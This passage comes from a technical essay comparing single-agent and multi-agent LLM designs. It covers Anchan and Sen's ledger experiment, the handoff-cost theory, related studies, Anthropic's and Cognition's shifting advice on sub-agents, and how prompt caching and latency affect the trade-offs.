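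The single agent also wrote more reasoning as its context grew, from about 20 tokens per step below 4,000 tokens of context to 153 above 30,000. The models in Rodionov's padding tests wrote less as theirs grew. A plausible reason for the difference is that the ledger agent had to search its record for old amounts. Because of the longer reasoning, 5.1% of its responses hit the token limit, compared with 0.13% for the five-step agents. The last column shows that the limit accounts for part of the steep rise, but not most of it.

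The curve does not isolate the effect of length, because a long ledger record also contains the model's earlier mistakes, which made new mistakes more likely in Sinha's tests. This hardly matters for choosing between the two designs, since a fresh context removes both the length and the old mistakes, except any that the note passes on. But it means the slope is not a fixed property of the model that can be applied to another task.

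### Measuring the cost of a handoff

To estimate $h$, Anchan and Sen took another 100 ledgers and had an agent process twelve transactions. The agent then processed the next five transactions twice from the same point, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh context with a note. They tried three limits on the note's length, which produced notes averaging 137, 183 and 255 tokens.

The agents that continued in the old conversation failed on 5.2% of the non-fee steps. Those that started from a note failed less often, on 3.2%, 2.0% and 1.8% of these steps, from the shortest notes to the longest.

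The handoff cost can still be positive, because the note's reader also had only about 1,600 tokens to read instead of 6,200. According to the curve, that difference should have reduced loss by 0.172 over the five transactions. The agents with medium-length notes reduced it by only 0.146, so the note added the remaining 0.026. One of the 100 medium notes also failed to carry the balance forward correctly, which adds 0.010. The total is $h = 0.036$, or roughly a 3.5% chance of ruin per handoff.

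The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with $h = 0$ and with an $h$ five times the estimate. The theory assumes that $h$ cannot be negative. Putting 0.036 and the curve's slope at short lengths into the square-root formula gives 4.8 transactions per agent, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. With $h = 0.18$, the formula would give about eleven.

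### The predictions and the results

Anchan and Sen used the curve and the handoff cost to calculate that five-step agents should start to do better at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They then tested both systems on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. In the table, a ledger counts as a success if every non-fee transaction changed the balance correctly and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. The last two columns use the simpler test of whether the final balance was exactly right.

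| Transactions | Predicted, single agent | Predicted, five-step agents | Observed, single agent | Observed, five-step agents | Final balance right, single agent | Final balance right, five-step agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The five-step agents did better at every length on both measures. The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, although the gap in final balance at 20 transactions only just passes the usual threshold ($p = 0.049$). Leaving out every ledger in which either system hit the token limit did not change the ranking. The predictions were at most nine points off.

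The curve comes from the single agent's own runs on these ledgers, so that agent's predicted success is close to a description of what it did. The forecast for the five-step agents is the real test because it used no data from their runs. But Anchan and Sen decided the details of the analysis, including how to treat fees, only after all the runs had finished, so this forecast is weaker evidence than one written down beforehand.

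The theory slightly underestimated the single agent, which Anchan and Sen attribute to failures that cluster on hard ledgers. I suspect the curve also contributes, because it averages over all steps, including those after an earlier mistake. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, an agent that has made none so far is more reliable than this average.

Even the winning system failed on nine ledgers in ten at 100 transactions. If each step failed 2% of the time, handoffs did no harm and the context did not grow, a ledger with 90 graded steps would still come out right only 16% of the time. Shorter contexts can restore an agent's reliability on short tasks but cannot raise it above that. Further improvement requires a way to catch errors, such as MAKER's voting.

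Separate contexts also meant much less reading. At 100 transactions, the single agent read 2.0 million tokens per ledger and the five-step agents read 0.2 million. Their notes made the five-step agents write more on short ledgers (1,611 tokens compared with 806 at 20 transactions), but the two systems wrote about the same amount at 100. Anchan and Sen matched the token allowance per step but gave the notes a separate one, so the budgets were not quite equal at 20 transactions.

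The experiment covers one small model on one task, with one number of steps per agent. The shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so the experiment did not test the theory's other prediction, that a single agent should win below the crossover. Running ledgers of six to nine transactions would not settle this, because a rough calculation from the measurements puts the single agent's lead there at two points at most, too small to detect with 100 ledgers.

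A better test would have agents hand off after every transaction. If the loss per handoff stayed at 0.036, the formula gives a crossover at 24 transactions, and at ten transactions these agents should trail the single agent by more than ten points. That result would show that the theory can predict when scoping hurts as well as when it helps.

### Why other researchers reached opposite conclusions

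Published proofs support both sides of this debate, and Anchan and Sen argue that the proofs conflict because each leaves out a cost that the others include.

The proofs in favour of a single agent assume a flat curve. Tran and Kiela tested damaged reasoning, but they set the amount of damage by hand, so their results cannot show how long a task must be before a single agent becomes the worse choice. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) use decision theory to prove a similar result, that agents without new observations cannot beat one ideal decision maker with the same information. Their ideal decision maker has no trouble with long records, so in the ledger theory its curve is flat.

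On the other side, Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that the relative gain from several agents grows without limit as a task gets longer. In their setting, $N$ agents attempt every step, and an aggregator picks out a correct answer with probability $r$ if there is one. If a single agent gets a step right with probability $\sigma$, the success rates over $d$ steps are

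$$\sigma^d \quad\text{and}\quad \left[r\left(1-(1-\sigma)^N\right)\right]^d.$$

(The paper's definition puts $r$ outside the power, but its proofs use this form.) With $\sigma = 0.9$, three agents and $r = 0.98$, the group succeeds 65% of the time over 20 steps, compared with 12% for the single agent. Over 50 steps, the success rates are 35% and 0.5%, respectively.

This has little to do with scoped contexts. The single agent's reliability stays at $\sigma$ however long its record grows, and there are no handoffs. The whole gain comes from trying each step three times, with independent errors and without counting the extra calls. Anchan and Sen prove that, at an equal budget, a large number of parallel attempts beats one long attempt only if the attempts share mistakes less often than a single agent errs when it has unlimited time to think. This condition does not depend on context length.

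Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six systems that automatically design teams of agents with a baseline in which one model answers five times and the majority answer wins. The baseline usually did at least as well and often cost less than a tenth as much. The researchers then built a task that should suit separate contexts. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors, and the goal is to find which investor could have reached a given profit first (or last).

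A hand-designed system raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5%, while the cost rose only from $478.40 to $554.82. One model call works out the structure of the problem. Then, for each investor, one agent extracts the relevant prices and dates, and another does the calculations from those extracts alone. An ordinary program runs these chains in parallel and picks the winner.

Anchan and Sen attribute this to fresh contexts, which spare each agent the full price tables. The experiment can't show that, because the system also divides the problem sensibly and leaves the final comparison to a program that doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. The length of the contexts is also unclear. Jwalapuram and colleagues give an average prompt of about 4,300 tokens in one place and more than 50,000 in another. The smaller figure is estimated from word counts, a method that tends to undercount the tokens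 in tables of numbers. If the prompts were a few thousand tokens long, length probably explains little of GPT-5's 39-point gain.

The automatic systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at several times the baseline's cost. Many of them did not really divide the work. Half of the 14 final designs from one system, AFlow, ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. The extra calls added cost, but each one still read the whole problem.

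The hand-built system barely improved GPT-4o, from 22.1% to 22.6%. This fits the theory, since a fresh context removes only the losses caused by length. If a model often gets the calculation wrong even when given a short extract, dividing the problem doesn't fix those errors.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also found that a team of agents can do better or worse than a single agent. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using the same tools and computing budget. The best result was on financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than the single agent. The worst was on a planning game, where every kind of team did between 39% and 70.0% worse.

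In Anchan and Sen's terms, the financial questions split into look-ups that have little to hand over, while each step of a plan depends on most of the others, so the handoff cost is higher. This is only a plausible interpretation, because Kim and colleagues measured neither a context curve nor a handoff cost. They suggest another reason, that dividing a fixed budget among several agents leaves each too little room to reason and use its tools. Anchan and Sen's theory mostly leaves this out, because it gives each step the same thinking budget in both designs and subtracts only what the notes use.

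## Sub-agents in deployed coding and research tools

Companies that sell agents had to choose between one context and several before most of these experiments were run. On 12 June 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers not to divide a task among agents. The next day, Anthropic described a research product that divides tasks this way and reported a large gain from it. Both companies have since moved towards a position between these two.

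### Opposite advice, one day apart

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the feature that lets Claude research a question on the web. A lead agent writes a plan and starts three to five sub-agents, which research different parts of the question at the same time, each in its own context. They return their findings, and the lead agent either finishes or starts more sub-agents. The lead agent also saves its plan to a separate memory, because the software cuts off its context at 200,000 tokens.

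With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. This is a relative gain given without the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly and sequentially and failed, while the lead agent split the list among sub-agents and found the answer.

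Much of the gain may come from extra computation. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fair test of separate contexts would give the single agent the same token budget. Xia and colleagues came close to this by having a monolithic agent answer each question eight times and take a vote. On average, this matched a single run with isolated subtasks.

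Early versions of the system also delegated poorly, starting 50 sub-agents for simple questions. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To remedy this, Anthropic had the lead agent write longer instructions that included an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

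Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, makes Cognition's case with an invented example in which an agent has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game where the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds a background like that of Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two. Yan argues that giving both sub-agents the original request would not be enough, because in a real product the request develops over a conversation, and the agent has often made several tool calls before it divides the work.

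Yan therefore wants agents to share their full records instead of single messages. But two sub-agents working at the same time still can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions". The sub-agent that draws the bird also chooses a style, even if no instruction mentions one. In the Santa Fe example, choosing a hire car means the hotel needs parking. Bui and colleagues measured this kind of conflict when their day planners, without a shared ledger, picked the same popular restaurants.

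Yan reports no measurements but gives an example from practice. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often got the edit wrong because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, it was more common for one model to both decide on the edit and make it. Yan's default is a single agent with one continuous context. For very long tasks, a separate model can compress the history, and Cognition had trained a small model to do this.

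Anthropic and Yan disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for tasks in which the agents need the same context or depend on one another, and gave most coding as an example. Yan did not object to the sub-agents in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, where the sub-agents at that time mostly answered questions and wrote no code. A sub-agent that only looks something up makes few decisions that other agents have to build on, so conflicts are rarer.

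### Both companies in 2026

Context windows have since grown, which weakens one reason for sub-agents. Yan's original reason for going beyond a simple single thread was that very large tasks overflow the window, and a million-token window overflows much later. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, argues that long contexts still cause trouble, for example when an error stays in the context or instructions contradict each other. In one case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in a Pokémon game looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. The guard in the original game wants lemonade, and only the 2004 remake has tea. A fresh context would have removed the mistaken goal, but the model probably knew about the tea from its training and could have made the same mistake again.

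Cognition now uses several agents in Devin, but only one writes code. The others contribute advice, and Cognition gives these agents very different amounts of context. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this arrangement works, while groups of agents that all write code in parallel still see little real use.

Cognition uses a reviewer agent to check the code changes that Devin, its coding agent, proposes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition found that the review works best when the reviewer starts with none of the coding agent's context, which is the opposite of Yan's 2025 advice to share full records. Yan gives context rot as one reason, since the coding agent may have been working for hours, while the reviewer reads only the changes and whatever it looks up. The reviewer also hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it can flag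 insecure code even if the user asked for it. The coding agent, which has the full history, then decides which findings to act on. Yan gives no figures for false alarms or for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's history.

Yan recommends that an adviser, by contrast, receive the full context of the model consulting it, because a partial context may leave out something important. Cognition let its small, fast model SWE-1.5 consult the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on difficult points, but SWE-1.5 was too weak to identify when to query the larger model and what to ask. The arrangement worked better when Claude and GPT models consulted each other.

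Devin can also split a large task, such as a feature that takes ten separate code changes, among copies of itself and manage their work. Yan lists the problems that Cognition had to fix. The managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and treated the copies as if they had the same context. The copies did not pass on discoveries that affected the others. These are all failures to pass the right information between agents, and Cognition was still working on them in April 2026. The company nevertheless sells the feature. Its *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* advertises that Devin splits big tasks across parallel agents, and Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, reports that a new version can oversee projects for days or weeks.

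Anthropic has become more cautious about using multiple agents. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) recommends starting with one agent, because several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. It suggests adding more when text from one subtask interferes with another, when subtasks can run in parallel, or when a single agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. In the first case, for example, a customer-support agent that is diagnosing a fault may need to look up an order. The lookup returns over 2,000 tokens of order history, which a sub-agent can reduce to the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

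Anthropic also recommends dividing work by the context it needs and not by the type of work, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Using several agents is not reliably faster either. In 2025, Anthropic reported that running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90%, but the comparison was with its earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. In January 2026, it warned that multi-agent systems often take longer than a single agent because they do much more computation.

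Anthropic's advice is not entirely consistent. The January post lists planning, implementing and testing the same feature as a bad way to divide work. In April, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommended a separate sub-agent for each of design, implementation and testing. It also advised keeping a chain of steps in one session when later steps need the full output of earlier ones. The two posts are compatible if the design fits into a short specification that can serve as a complete handoff note, but not if the tester has to know why the implementer made certain choices.

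By October, Anthropic was advising many large customers to remove sub-agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes the typical problem as a company giving each of its teams a sub-agent. One company's customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialist sub-agents, which made it slow and its tone hard to keep consistent. Anthropic reports that a single agent with skills often produced better work than either sub-agents or one huge prompt, frequently at a lower cost. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that the agent loads when needed. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the article, one customer found its single agent about twice as fast as its earlier multi-agent system. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check the comparisons.

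Anthropic still recommends sub-agents in essentially the same three situations as in January, so the change is mostly in what it treats as the default.

### The same instructions, loaded or delegated

A skill can also run in its own context, with the main agent passing the task to a sub-agent that starts with the skill's instructions. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence et al., 2026) compares this with the usual method, in which the agent loads the instructions into its main context. The comparison used 64 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark of long tasks from many fields, and models ranging from small versions of Qwen3.5 to GPT-5.3 Codex.

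The result depended on how the skills were written. With the benchmark's own human-written skills, loading did as well as sub-agents or better for every model. Those skills mostly describe useful knowledge and rarely specify what a worker needs to receive or what it should return. The researchers then produced new skills with step-by-step instructions and an explicit contract for inputs and outputs. For example, one skill turns a security scanner's output into a clean list of vulnerabilities. Its contract specifies the inputs as the location of the scanner's report, the severity filter and the column names, and the output as a list with eight named fields. With the new skills, sub-agents did better than loading, and smaller models gained the most.

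The contract helps because it lists what the handoff note should include and what the sub-agent should return, so neither agent has to guess. HyMem's forms with fixed fields have a similar purpose.

But a coding tool made the new skills from successful runs on the same tasks, each of which GPT-5.3 Codex had tried three times. Another agent had therefore already solved each task, and its solution could be divided at natural points, which is close to the best possible case for sub-agents. An agent with a new task has to find those points itself, and the results with the original skills show how well agents perform when no one has marked them.

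Sub-agents had a lower peak context length on more than 80% of tasks for the stronger models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6. For weaker models, the reduction was smaller, and the peak was sometimes higher. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think this is because weaker agents with loaded skills often stopped early, before their context had grown, like the search agents in Xia's study. Sub-agents used substantially more tokens in total because the main agent has to repeat information that each new context needs.

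To test the effect of a fuller context, the researchers added descriptions of tools that the task did not need. Performance fell with both methods, but more slowly with sub-agents. In another test, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, they arranged the skills in a hierarchy whose upper entries only point to other skills. Performance was best when those upper entries were loaded into the main context and the skills that do the work ran as sub-agents. This agrees with Anthropic's October advice to fold routers, which only decide where a request goes, into the main agent. It gives less support to folding in specialists, at least when their inputs and outputs are clear.

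### How much of a session is unrelated

How much a product can save by separating contexts depends on how many unrelated subtasks its sessions contain. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, whose replay cut input tokens by 8% to 33%, used GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, to label which earlier steps each step depended on. Longer runs had more parallel threads and longer chains of dependent steps, and their dependency graphs grew from 7 levels in the shortest runs to 23 in the longest.

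The researchers acknowledge that the savings in the replay are an upper limit, because the labeller could look back over a finished run, whereas a working agent has to judge what it will need later. To see how much a working agent could save, they built software that shortens the record during the run. It classifies steps by type, such as searching, reading or editing, and groups neighbouring steps of the same type. It replaces every six groups with a summary that mostly lists which tools the agent called and drops most of the output.

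Each of these replacements removed an average of 91% of the tokens it covered. On 100 coding tasks with GPT-6 Luna, this method alone cut the old text that the model reread by 25%, but the agent made 9% more tool calls because it had to refetch dropped information, and the cost fell by only 6%. The method finds subtask boundaries by a crude rule, so software that recognised subtasks properly might save more.

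Real sessions may offer more to save than these benchmarks because they are longer. About 18,000 recorded Claude Code and OpenAI Codex sessions averaged 84 to 87 steps and 99,000 to 140,000 tokens, two or three times as long as the benchmark runs. The researchers could not replay these sessions because the records omit tool outputs.

Separate contexts also leave in some irrelevant text. In the benchmark runs, agents later used only 27% of the text their tools returned. Much of the rest was probably irrelevant even to the subtask that requested it, and a sub-agent has to read it just as a single agent does.

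### What prompt caching does to the price

The savings from scoping look smaller in money than in tokens, because providers charge much less for text that a model has already read. For each token, a model computes numbers that its attention mechanism uses when processing every later token. These numbers depend only on the text up to that point. With prompt caching, if a new request starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored numbers and compute only the rest. This suits a monolithic history, since each request repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Any change near the start makes the stored numbers for everything after it unusable.

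Take the earlier example of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, and suppose that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Over the whole task, the single history contains 100,000 new tokens, and the model rereads another 2,450,000. In units of one normally priced token, the cost is

$$100{,}000 + 0.1 \times 2{,}450{,}000 = 345{,}000.$$

Five subtasks of ten steps contain the same 100,000 new tokens but need only 450,000 tokens of rereading, so they cost

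$$100{,}000 + 0.1 \times 450{,}000 = 145{,}000.$$

Without caching, five contexts would be 4.6 times cheaper than one, and with caching they are 2.4 times cheaper. The advantage of 200,000 can also disappear. Suppose each sub-agent first has to read $x$ tokens that the single agent would already have had in its history. It pays the full price for them once and a tenth of the price on each of its nine later steps, or $1.9x$ in all. Five sub-agents use up the advantage when

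$$5 \times 1.9x = 200{,}000, \quad\text{so } x \approx 21{,}000.$$

Current prices favour the single history more than this. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* lists Amazon's cloud prices for several models. Reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-6 Luna, but only a twentieth for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Storing new text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price for all four. The table repeats the calculation for each case.

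| Prices | One history | Five subtasks | Extra reading per subtask that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 2,550,000 | 550,000 | 40,000 tokens |
| Cached text at a tenth | 345,000 | 145,000 | 21,000 tokens |
| Cached text at a tenth, storing at 1.25 (GPT-6 Luna) | 370,000 | 170,000 | 18,600 tokens |
| Cached text at a twentieth, storing at 1.25 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5) | 247,500 | 147,500 | 11,800 tokens |

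With Opus 5.5, the input for the whole task costs about $1.09 as one history and $0.65 as five subtasks. Both designs produce about the same amount of output, which costs five times as much per token as normal input, so the total cost differs by a smaller percentage than the input cost.

The 11,800 tokens in the last row are fewer than the roughly 12,800 that Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up before the user types anything. If each of the five contexts stored its own copy of that text, the copies would use up about 61,000 of the 100,000 tokens that separation saves. Contexts that begin with identical text could avoid most of this duplication by sharing one stored copy.

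According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Explore sub-agent, which can search code but not change it, starts without the project's instruction file to keep research fast and cheap. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in that file, so a rule there reaches Explore only if the main agent passes it on.

Several other choices change the calculation:

- **A cheaper model for the subtasks.** Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5. If the single agent runs on Opus and the five sub-agents on Sonnet, each sub-agent can read about 41,000 extra tokens before the saving disappears.
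- **Inherited history.** A branch in context folding starts with the main thread's exact text, so it can read that text at the cached price. Over ten steps at a twentieth, inheriting 34,000 cached tokens costs as much as reading 10,000 new ones. But the inherited text still lengthens the context, and a different model, such as Cognition's adviser, can't use the stored numbers at all.
- **Very long histories.** The GPT models charge twice the normal price for input once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. Short contexts never reach that limit.

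Caching also makes it expensive to trim a history. If an agent deletes 10,000 old tokens from the start of its record and 20,000 remain after them, the provider has to store the 20,000 again at 1.25 times the normal price, which costs as much as 25,000 normally priced tokens. Cached tokens are read at a twentieth of the normal price, so the deletion saves the equivalent of only 500 tokens per step and takes about 50 steps to pay off. A sub-agent that returns a short result avoids this cost because the main record only grows at the end.

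None of this affects how well the model works. If each of the five sub-agents read 21,000 extra tokens, the two designs would cost the same, but each sub-agent's context would peak at about 41,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 for the single history. Whether sub-agents are then the better choice depends on the context curve and the handoff cost in Anchan and Sen's theory.

### Waiting for a new context

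A new context also takes longer to start, because the model must process any text the provider hasn't cached before it can produce its first token. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) shows that this wait rises sharply whenever an agent's software summarises its history, moves old tool results into files, or starts a separate context for a subtask.

Pan and colleagues' remedy is to prepare the new context in the background while the agent is still working with the old one. Suppose the software will eventually replace each tool result with a line naming the file that contains it. The replacement is known as soon as the result arrives, and later events cannot change it. The server can therefore process the shortened version piece by piece and switch to it when the old context reaches its limit. This works for any change that the software can make to each part of the record independently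 of what comes afterwards. They show that common ways of summarising and isolating contexts also meet this condition.

Preparing ahead made the wait up to 11.9 times shorter, but only at the moments when the context changes. It requires control of the server that runs the model, which most developers who rent a model from Anthropic or OpenAI don't have. The delay matters most to a user waiting for each reply, and much less in a research job that runs for several minutes.
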